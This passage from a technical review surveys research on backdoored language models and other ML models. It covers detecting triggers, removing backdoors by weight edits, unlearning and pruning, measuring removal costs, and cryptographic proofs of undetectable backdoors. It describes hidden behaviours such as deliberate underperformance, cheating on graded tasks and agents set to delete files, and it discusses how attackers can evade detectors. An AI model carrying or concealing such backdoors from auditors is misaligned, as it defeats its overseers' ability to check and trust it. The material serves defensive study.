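The poisoning was also unusually heavy. Half the examples in the fixed-payload training data contained the trigger, and the experimenters trained until the models stopped improving. Both choices probably encourage memorization. A model might leak less if the attacker used fewer poisoned samples or a trigger with no fixed wording.

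A September 2026 experiment on the second possibility supports this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5 percent of its training examples contained the trigger, in many different wordings. Only one of the model's 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", so a method that looks for recurring strings would have had almost no relevant text to search. The researchers sampled texts of up to 30 tokens and did not run Microsoft's full procedure, so the result tests the idea behind the leaking step and not the scanner as a whole.

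### How many tests are enough

Suppose each test brings out the payload with probability p, independently of the others. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

In the Jane Street contest's warm-up model, the payload appeared in 8 of about 1,200 answers to the first digits of pi, so p was about 0.0067. Someone who had guessed the trigger and tried it 100 times would have had about a 51 percent chance (0.9933^100) of never seeing the payload. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 448 tries. The number of tries needed is roughly proportional to 1/p, so a backdoor that fires a tenth as often takes about ten times as many tries to find.

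For testers who don't know the trigger, p is much smaller. If one in a million of their prompts contains the trigger by chance, and it works every time, they have a 99 percent chance of missing it with 10,000 prompts. They would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

If n tests produce no payload, a tester can be 95 percent confident that p, the probability that an input triggers the payload, is below about 3/n. This limit holds only for inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. An attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every input and may see the payload every time.

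### Comparing activations

Activation-matched fine-tuning gets more information from each test, because a prompt can be useful even if it doesn't trigger the payload. As the previous section described, the defender trains a clean reference model to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for new prompts on which the two models differ. If h_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l for prompt x, the training minimizes

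the sum over prompts x and layers l of ‖h_l^reference(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖².

The suspect model has to do extra processing, which the reference model has not learned, to decide whether a prompt meets the trigger's condition. This processing can also show up on related prompts that don't meet it. With the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary questions about the books ranked first out of 518 groups of prompts. The method also helped with the 512 generated texts, where the only "Goblet of Fire" question ranked second, behind the number 13427.

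The table adds results for models not covered in the previous section. As before, a perfect ranking of the prompt groups scores 1. The researchers measured the gap between the models using both the distance and the angle between the lists of activations.

| Hidden behavior | Random order | By distance | By angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Sexist replies to racist messages | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
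| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Political slant toward federal employees who ask about policy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Cheating on automatically graded coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

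Neither measure is always better, and an owner wouldn't know in advance which to use. The perfect score for the cheating model is less impressive than it looks, because developers had trained that model almost entirely on graded coding tasks. Its activations on prompts about grading might differ from the reference's even if it had never learned to cheat. The political slant better shows what the method can do. That backdoor requires two conditions at once, and the method ranked groups of prompts related to each individual condition near the top.

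The reference model matters a good deal. When the researchers checked two of the Qwen models against a Llama model, the scores by distance fell from 0.78 to 0.48 and from 0.75 to 0.44. These were still better than random order, but few relevant groups remained in the top ten, which is about as far as a busy auditor might read.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the reference's. After testing this on the Harry Potter model, they concluded that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But their figures show that an attacker can partly do both. At one setting, the backdoor still worked on 48 percent of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st place to 31st. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept the lower reliability. However,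 the payload also appeared on 8 percent of prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to discover by accident.

Each check requires a short training run on the reference model. All the experiments together took tens of chip-hours, so at $3 per chip-hour, one check of a model with 7 to 9 billion weights probably costs less than $25. That excludes the time a person needs to find a working trigger from the ranked subjects. The researchers outline how a language model could do this work but have not tested it.

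## Removing backdoors by unlearning, pruning and weight edits

A model still has its backdoor after a scanner recovers the trigger. Clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors but barely affects others, so researchers have developed more targeted methods. These methods differ most in whether the owner must already know the exact trigger, the general kind of payload, or neither.

### When the owner knows the trigger

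An owner who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compared this approach with a method of their own called NEEDLE, which edits the weights without any training. NEEDLE relies on the observation that a trigger shifts a model's activations mostly along a single direction. It takes four steps:

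1. Run 100 prompts through the model with and without the trigger. At each layer, subtract the average activations without the trigger from those with it. After a small adjustment, this gives the backdoor direction b.
2. Collect 100 pairs of answers to harmful requests, where the model refused in one answer and complied in the other. Find four directions, R, that capture most of the difference between refusing and complying.
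3. In layers 12 to 34, edit the weight matrices so that they can no longer add anything to the activations along b, while their contribution along R stays the same.
4. After editing each layer, apply a small correction, because the edits to earlier layers have changed its inputs.

If W is one of these matrices and u is the part of b that lies outside R, the edit in the third step is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

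Because bᵀu equals ‖u‖², bᵀW′ is zero, so the edited matrix has no output along b. The output along R does not change because u is perpendicular to R.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on two models with about 4 billion weights and three payloads: an insult, a refusal to answer harmless requests, and a fake secret key inserted into code. The table gives attack success for two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a statement of the current year.

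| Model and payload | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the trigger | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 100%, 100% | 22.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 3%, 0.5% |
| Gemma, refusal | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0%, 6.5% |
| Gemma, secret key | 98.5%, 98.5% | 98%, 95% | 84%, 91.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen, insult | 100%, 100% | 3.5%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 2%, 1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 97.5%, 99% | 92%, 99.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 11.5%, 15.5% |
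| Qwen, secret key | 99%, 99% | 98.5%, 99% | 85.5%, 90% | 0%, 0% |

The secret-key rows probably understate how well fine-tuning with the trigger works. That backdoor activates only when the trigger accompanies a request for code, but the fine-tuning used 100 general instructions, while NEEDLE used coding prompts. The model already answered most of the general instructions normally, so the training had little to correct. An owner who fine-tuned on triggered coding prompts might do much better than 84 to 91.5 percent.

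NEEDLE's side effects were small on average. The models' scores on general tests fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The share of harmful requests they answered rose by 4 percentage points for Gemma and fell by 4 for Qwen, although the fall came almost entirely from one of the six Qwen models. Removing the insult backdoor from Gemma raised harmful answers by 6 points when the refusal directions were protected, compared with 14 points without this protection.

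The same protection is why the refusal backdoor was the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. The backdoor's payload is a refusal, so the direction NEEDLE tries to delete lies largely among those it tries to keep. Fine-tuning with the trigger removed this backdoor almost completely, but it also increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE.

The method also reduced an insult backdoor's success rate from 100 to 0.5 percent in a model with 12 billion weights. It should need little computing, since it only runs the model on a few hundred texts and solves some equations. Recovering the trigger beforehand takes more resources. Microsoft's scanner might find the trigger, but it often finds only a fragment, and a fragment that works half the time would presumably give a less accurate direction in the method's first step.

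### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A model owner who does not know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor and then train it away. If the two backdoors share part of their mechanism, unlearning the owner's may also disable the attacker's.

Backdoors probably share some components because a backdoor can produce its payload using abilities the model already has. According to earlier work summarized by Antoun and colleagues, the models that switch to French after a Latin phrase combine the trigger's tokens into one signal in the early layers. This signal passes through the middle layers, and the last layer turns it into French words. The models learned to write French from their ordinary training data, and the trigger only activates this ability. A model could therefore recognize two triggers for French in different ways but use the same later stages for both.

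In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for such overlap in backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They measured the average change each trigger caused in the activations and compared these changes between pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, pairs of triggers of the same type had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Pairs of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean writing style, often had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise only because the triggered answers resemble each other.

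The defense uses 200 examples to plant the "dummy" backdoor and 200 more to remove it. Planting also uses some ordinary refusals to preserve the model's safety training. At the paper's batch size, removal takes about 125 steps. The table compares the defense with others on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

| Defense | Trigger: random string | Trigger: Shakespearean style | Trigger: sentence structure |
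|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The second row is an important control because the dummy method ends by training the model to refuse harmful requests, which might disable a jailbreak backdoor by itself. Training on refusals without a dummy trigger left much of the backdoor in place. BEEAR, which looks for disturbances that bring out bad answers and trains against them, came closest on the random string, but it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

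The style trigger was the hardest to remove for every defense in the table. A writing style is spread over the whole prompt, so a defense has no single token whose effect it can cancel. The style trigger could still be removed, even though the dummy's own trigger was just a word.

Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of usefulness, which is true of the Llama and Qwen models. But the Mistral models they cleaned after training lost about 10 to 15 percent of their helpfulness score.

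The method mainly requires the owner to guess what kind of payload the attacker chose. A dummy that inserted an insult did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. An owner who doesn't suspect a particular kind of payload could plant several dummies with different payloads, but this would take more computing and might reduce the model's performance.

### How far unlearning spreads

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied which other backdoors are removed when a model unlearns one. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, using three unusual words as the trigger for each backdoor. The payloads came in pairs: French or German text, positive or negative sentiment, upper or lower case, and the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained the model to ignore one trigger and measured how well the others still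 worked.

In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, unlearning the German trigger also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either of the two case triggers. Unlearning the "BOB" trigger left the French one almost unchanged. As a control, the researchers trained the model for just as long on text without triggers. This weakened none of the backdoors, so further training alone did not cause the suppression.

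In all six models, however, removing the other backdoors hardly affected the fixed sentences. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on broader or more robust mechanisms than a general behavior does. This gap is less serious for defenders because BAIT and Microsoft's scanner detect fixed payloads best. A dummy can also work against a fixed phrase if it uses the same phrase. When Iwahana and colleagues did this with an insult, attack success fell from at least 96 percent to at most 3 percent.

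Planting the backdoor took 50 steps and removing it took 20. Each step used 1,024 samples of 4,096 tokens, so removal processed about 84 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, that requires about 4 × 10^18 operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need just under three hours, which costs about $8 at $3 an hour. An owner who has to plant a backdoor first would pay about $30 in total, close to the attacker's $21 for 50 steps, and would not need to search for the trigger.

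### 115 attempts on agents

The same approach has less certain results in agents. Huang and colleagues gave agents backdoors that set off harmful actions, such as deleting files or transferring money. They then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, and trained the agents to ignore the second trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the second backdoor's action. This happened mainly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, and in those cases the original action never survived intact.

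The unlearning step then removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. In one version, the agent learned to continue the user's task when it encountered the defender's trigger. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs, and the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. In the other version, the agent learned to name the trigger, decline the planted action and continue the task. This version was somewhat less effective, with attack success below 5 percent in 14 of 18 runs.

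Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once, since they need only one to survive. In models with two to four backdoors, planting another erased only 28 of the 78 original ones, or about 36 percent. Unlearning was still effective. In a test where the defender knew none of the original triggers, planting and then unlearning a new backdoor removed 19 of the 21 original ones. In another test, the defender knew one original trigger and unlearned it directly, which also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Failures were most common when the known trigger was a range of internet addresses.

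These success rates may be too optimistic for backdoors made by an unknown attacker. The researchers built the attacker's and defender's backdoors from the same template, which made the agent announce the trigger in its reasoning, with a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!", before it carried out the planted action. That common format nearly guarantees that the two backdoors share a mechanism. It might explain why unlearning spread between different harmful actions here, while Iwahana and colleagues found little transfer between different kinds of payload. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, and Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately makes a backdoor's activity unlike that of a likely dummy backdoor.

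### Weakening a few neurons

Other methods try to locate the neurons that carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, but a language model uses its neurons for so many tasks that inactivity on a sample of inputs is a poor guide to which ones carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCNIP, a method for jailbreak backdoors that instead looks for neurons that react to a trigger.

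The method first searches for a substitute trigger, a string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It starts from "!!!" and replaces one token at a time. It then compares each neuron's average activity on harmful requests that include the string with its average activity on ordinary and harmful requests that don't. If the string makes a neuron's activity rise sharply or change sign, the method shrinks that neuron's weights. This affected about 0.1 percent of neurons.

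Across five models and four types of attack, average attack success with the original triggers fell from 65 to 2.5 percent. By comparison, it was 23 percent after fine-tuning on safety examples and 30 percent after a general pruning method. The models kept about 97 percent of their performance on conversation, coding and everyday instructions. The weakest result was for Llama 2, where attack success was still 10 percent. It was 7 percent for a version with 70 billion weights.

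The search found strings that looked nothing like the real triggers, and some worked better than the real ones. Some of these strings may be natural trojans, which also exist in clean models, so a successful search would be poor evidence of tampering. This may not matter for removal, since weakening the neurons also disabled the original triggers.

DeCNIP needs only 50 harmful questions and 100 ordinary ones. Most of its computation goes into the search, which has to calculate gradients through the whole model. In the experiments, the search kept a string only if it worked at least 90 percent as often as the original trigger. A real owner would not know that trigger and would have to guess the threshold.

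### Using only clean data

CROW, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires no trigger, real or substitute. It is based on the idea that activations normally change smoothly from one layer to the next and that a trigger disrupts this. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty for abrupt changes in the direction of activations between layers, including when the input is slightly perturbed. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this took 100 clean examples and 60 fine-tuning steps.

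The results of CROW depend heavily on who ran it and on which model:

| Tested by | Models | Attack success before | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma, 4 billion weights | 99.5% | 5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen, 4 billion | 99% | 63% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion | 78–93% | 76–91% |
| Li and colleagues | Five models, average | 65% | 45% |

The one good result came with damage to the Gemma models, which lost 15 percent of their general performance and answered harmful requests about 20 percentage points more often. All three groups were testing CROW as a competitor to their own method, mostly with its recommended settings, so tuning it for each model might give better results. But an owner who doesn't have the trigger can't measure whether the tuning is working.

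*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes a backdoor with clean knowledge, added to both the weights and the prompt. It assumes that a customer has hired an untrusted company to fine-tune a model. The customer trains a second copy on a clean subset of less than 10 percent of the data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. The customer also adds short explanations of the prompt's key words to each request, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Training the second copy takes more compute than a weight edit, and the explanations lengthen every request.

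Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five language models against eight attacks, including some triggered by a topic or writing style. They report that it reduced attack success by up to 98 percent with little effect on clean accuracy. The customer in this scenario has the advantage of having supplied the original model and knowing which training data is clean. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger may have neither the original model nor training data known to be clean.

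### How much performance a removal costs

The performance losses above compare a backdoored model before and after treatment, which can be misleading because the treatment might also change a model that never had a backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) proposes putting a twin model through the same defense. The twin is trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but has no backdoor. (In most tests, its training data still included ten poisoned images because the software did not accept zero, but these were too few to plant the backdoor.) The method is named after the weight of a container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of the contents.

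Here are their average results for fine-tuning an image classifier with a backdoor of the BadNets type, reconstructed from the gaps and losses they report:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 points |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 points |

A normal report would give the effect of the defense as a loss of 1.01 points. The unpoisoned twin lost 0.13 points to the same fine-tuning, which leaves 1.01 − 0.13 = 0.88 points connected with the poisoning. After fine-tuning, however, the backdoored model scored 93.58 − 90.64 = 2.94 points lower than the twin. This gap is larger than 0.88 points because the backdoored model was already 2.06 points behind before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues show that these measurements aren't enough to determine how much of the 0.88 or the 2.94 points is due to removing the backdoor,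 so they recommend reporting the twin's loss and the final gap next to the usual figure.

For other defenses the twin lost more than the backdoored model. One unlearning method, SAU, cost the backdoored model 1.39 points and the twin 2.70. This matters to an owner who treats every download as a precaution. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the expected loss per model from SAU is

0.999 × 2.70 + 0.001 × 1.39 = 2.70 points,

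which is almost exactly the twin's loss and about twice the figure that a normal report would give.

The usual figure can even have the wrong sign. In BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defenses, the settings for three of the sixteen attacks never reduce the learning rate, so training ends before the model reaches its best accuracy. Fine-tuning then completes the training, and the defense appears to raise accuracy. For one of these attacks, three related defenses raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defenses lowered it by 0.78 points. Of the 48 defense papers they read in full, two claimed to remove backdoors without losing accuracy on the basis of results that depended on this flaw.

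Their main experiments cover only image classifiers, but something similar may affect the language-model results. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models with the insult backdoor averaged about 64 percent on general tests, while one with the refusal backdoor averaged 70 percent. Clean fine-tuning raised the insult models' scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points and that refusal model's by only 0.5. Inserting the backdoor had probably damaged the insult models, and fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. If so, NEEDLE's loss of less than 1 percent is measured from an already reduced score, and comparison with an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned would show how far below normal the cleaned model remains.

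### Removed or only suppressed?

An attack success rate near zero shows that the trigger no longer produces the payload, but the mechanism linking them may still be in the model. The most direct test is to retrain the cleaned model on a few poisoned samples, which brought backdoors back in the image classifiers described earlier. Kim and colleagues leave this test of NEEDLE to future work.

NEEDLE's design suggests that part of the backdoor remains. It doesn't edit the first eleven layers, so anything there that recognizes the trigger is still in place. Editing Gemma's early layers as well reduced attack success for the insult from 3 percent to zero, but increased the loss of general performance from 0.2 percent to about 4 percent. NEEDLE also only sets the output along one direction to zero, and later training could presumably restore that output.

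In Huang and colleagues' agents, recognizing a trigger was clearly separate from acting on it. After the agent was trained to name the defender's trigger and decline to act on it, it still named the trigger every time but almost never carried out the planted action. For the attacker's trigger, the evidence comes from one cleaned model, whose intermediate activations the researchers translated into the words those activations made more likely. The model behaved normally when it met the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten in some layers.

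Li and colleagues found a similar trace after DeCNIP. Harmful requests with the trigger followed a different path through the middle layers than the same requests without it, and the paths converged only near the last layers, where the model refused. The cleaned models evidently still processed the trigger differently from ordinary text.

A model's remaining ability to recognize the trigger is harmless as long as nothing connects it to the payload. It might even help a monitor notice that someone is trying the trigger. But it could also make the backdoor easier to restore, since new training would only have to rebuild the connection. Measuring how much easier requires the retraining test, which needs the original trigger.

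## What cryptographic proofs say about detection and removal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the earlier cases, by contrast, a better detector might have found the backdoors that were missed.

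Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and could then sell this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but this won't reveal misbehavior on inputs that almost never occur. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from one that honest training would have produced. Such a model must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would tell them apart.

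### Testers who see only the answers

The theorem covers every kind of classifier when testers can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The owner of a signature scheme signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, even after seeing many valid ones.

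A dishonest trainer can build a digital signature check into a model, so that a validly signed input produces the attacker's answer and every other input produces the normal one. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Finding one signed input doesn't help someone make another, so a bank employee who catches one doctored application can't use it to create a second.

Reading the model's code can expose the backdoor. According to The Next Web (2022), an engineer who looked closely at the architecture would see that somebody had added a signature mechanism. But reading the code doesn't help anyone find a trigger, because the code contains only the public key.

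Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The 2022 paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would, however, notice that the training had no effect.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a signature backdoor for image classification. It worked against testers without the key, but checking the signatures took a lot of computation. The theorem covers only the model's answers, so a customer might still notice the delay caused by these checks.

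### Testers who can read the weights

When testers can see every weight and all the training data, the 2022 proof covers only random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks. Each has a single hidden layer whose weights start as random numbers. The attacker can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and change only those random numbers, by drawing them from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. To distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For the Fourier models, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an implementation of the Fourier version.

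This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures. The attacker triggers it by adding the same secret change to any input, so someone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference.

The bank could also prevent the tampering by supplying its own random numbers and demanding a mathematical proof that the company had used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits only customers who can specify the training themselves and are buying computing power, not those who are paying for the company's expertise.

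### What "efficient" means

In these theorems, a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The attacker's running time also stays within such a limit, but every known method of breaking the cryptography takes time that grows much faster.

For example, suppose a tester has to guess a 128-bit secret key, which has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A million machines that each tried a trillion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If the attacker doubles the key's length and signing time grows with the cube of the length, signing takes eight times as long, while the tester's search takes 3.4 × 10^38 times as long.

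A better tool, such as a faster scanner, could shift the balance in the earlier comparisons. Here, such a tool would have to break the underlying cryptography. The computation the defender needs therefore has no practical upper limit, while the attacker still needs little.

The result depends on unproven assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also describes only how the required computation grows, so it doesn't give the number of chip-hours needed to test a particular network.

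### Obfuscated networks and later extensions

The 2022 paper left open whether an attacker could hide a backdoor from people who can read the weights of more general networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible if developers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A developer might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data.

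The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest developer adds a backdoor before obfuscating. The clean and backdoored circuits give different outputs only on inputs that nobody can find without the key, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the obfuscated versions of these circuits are also indistinguishable.

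| Result | Models covered | What the tester sees | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, 2022 | Any classifier | Answers | No |
| Random features, 2022 | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Obfuscation, 2024 | Any network obfuscated after training | Weights | No |

For language models, they propose using steganography, which conceals one message inside another, to hide the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt. They call their constructions "purely theoretical". They discuss possible defenses but say an attacker could modify the backdoor to withstand them. In the version for ordinary networks, the trigger sits in the least significant digits of the input, so rounding every input would presumably erase it, though an attacker who expected this could put the trigger somewhere else.

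Obfuscation of this strength is still far from practical, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). That paper instead studies deep networks whose weights are visible, and defines undetectability statistically. Under this definition, the clean and backdoored weights follow nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester tell them apart.

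Two other papers from 2026 deal with image classifiers that have already been trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extends cryptographic undetectability to such models, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* addresses networks with many layers. The second paper explains that this was difficult because trained weights have no exact standard for what a clean network looks like, and because a change in one layer also affects the layers after it. The 2022 proof has such a standard because its honest weights come from a known random distribution.

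### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless even if no test can detect it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example adds two numbers using random intermediate sums. This method can fail when inputs are points in a bounded region. It would answer a query x using a random point u and the point x − u, but x − u may lie outside the region or in a part the attacker has corrupted.

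Their solution uses two random points on a straight line through the query. Suppose a model computes a score from two numbers, and the correct rule is

h(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1.

The correct score for (0.2, 0.4) is 2.6, but the attacker has made the model answer 50. The owner can recover the correct score without running the model on that input:

1. Draw a random input, say (0.5, 0.1). The model answers 2.3.
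2. Draw a second random input on the line between the first one and the query, or on its extension beyond the first. Suppose it is (0.35, 0.25), which is exactly halfway. The model answers 2.45.
3. Continue the line to the query. The score rose by 0.15 over the first half of the distance, so it should rise by another 0.15 over the second half, which gives 2.6.

The method chooses the second point's distance from the query in such a way that each point, taken by itself, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. If the attacker has corrupted 1 percent of inputs, at most about 2 percent of pairs contain a bad point. The owner repeats the procedure with 15 pairs and takes the median. At least eight pairs would have to be bad to spoil the result, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. (The full method also discards pairs whose points are too close together, but this changes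 little in two dimensions.)

An older defense, randomized smoothing, averages the model's answers at points close to the query. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers at every point near a chosen input, which barely changes overall accuracy. The line method avoids this problem by drawing points from the entire region rather than only near the query.

The guarantee holds only if the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule, the inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region (one without dents or holes), and the model is accurate on at least 99 percent of inputs. The owner can check the accuracy with a modest number of labeled examples, but largely has to assume that the linear rule holds.

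The method also takes more computation and loses some precision. The example needs 30 calls to the model instead of one. The general proof uses conservative constants, and its procedure makes up to 6,400 calls to bring the chance of failure below 0.02 percent. At one second per call, one answer would take almost two hours.

The loss of precision is worse. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random points lie close to the edge of the region, so the two points are often at similar distances from the query. Extending the line back to the query then magnifies small errors in the model's answers. With n input numbers, the model must usually be accurate to within δ/(20n) to give a final answer accurate to within δ. For 1,000 input numbers and an allowed error of 1, the model must usually be accurate to within 0.00005.

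Goldwasser and colleagues use some correctly labeled examples to reduce this loss for linear rules with ordinary random noise. The loss is much larger for curved rules. If the rule is a polynomial of degree d with n inputs, the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which is 16 million for 1,000 inputs and degree 2. No method can avoid growth of this general kind without labeled examples.

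Removal also provably has to rely on some structure in the correct answers. If the correct answer to each input is decided by an independent coin toss, knowing the answers to some inputs doesn't help predict the others, so cleaning the model takes about as many examples as learning the task from scratch.

### When the defender holds a possible trigger

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, studied a case more favorable to the defender. In the game by Christiano and colleagues introduced near the start, the defender gets a possible trigger along with the function, like a monitor that checks each request as it arrives. The researchers chose this version because the 2022 theorem already rules out finding some backdoors from the model alone.

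The trigger is chosen at random. The attacker must choose both the original function and the altered one from an agreed class, and the two may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d · ε, up to the 50 percent of a pure guess. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker may change, and d is the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in 10 million, the error is on the order of 0.01 percent. If the attacker may change one in 1,000, the defender is guaranteed nothing better than a guess.

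It may seem odd that a rarer change is easier to catch. The reason is that a class of limited flexibility contains few functions that make an exception for so few inputs, and those functions look unusual beside their neighbors. The defender can exploit this by learning a substitute:

1. Label a random sample of inputs with the suspect function. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs.
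2. Learn a new function from these examples and use it to predict the answer for the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, treat the input as a trigger.

If an efficient program can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient program can also defend the class. The reverse does not hold, because some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

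Detecting a backdoor can be much easier in a decision tree, which sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to an answer. If every combination of input values is equally likely, a path with 30 tests receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 paths, those with at least 30 tests together receive fewer than one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path in either the original tree or the altered one, and a random trigger is unlikely to have followed a long path in the original. The defender can therefore count the tests each input goes through in the altered tree and flag any input that needs too many. This requires no examples and only one run of the tree.

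Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient backdoor defense for general logical circuits of reasonable size. Even with the complete circuit and the actual trigger, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guessing.

### How far this reaches trained language models

For open models, the proofs are a warning that undetectable backdoors may be possible. They don't show that the backdoors people plant today are undetectable, and the weight edits described earlier left visible traces. The obfuscation theorem compares a backdoored network only with an honestly obfuscated one. Both would look strange among the ordinary models on a public hub, so an owner could reject both.

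The closest result for language models is from 2024, when Draguns and colleagues built backdoors by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes these backdoors as impossible for any efficient tester to set off, even one who can read the weights. But the construction is not fully undetectable, so a tester might find that the network contains something hidden without learning the trigger or the payload.

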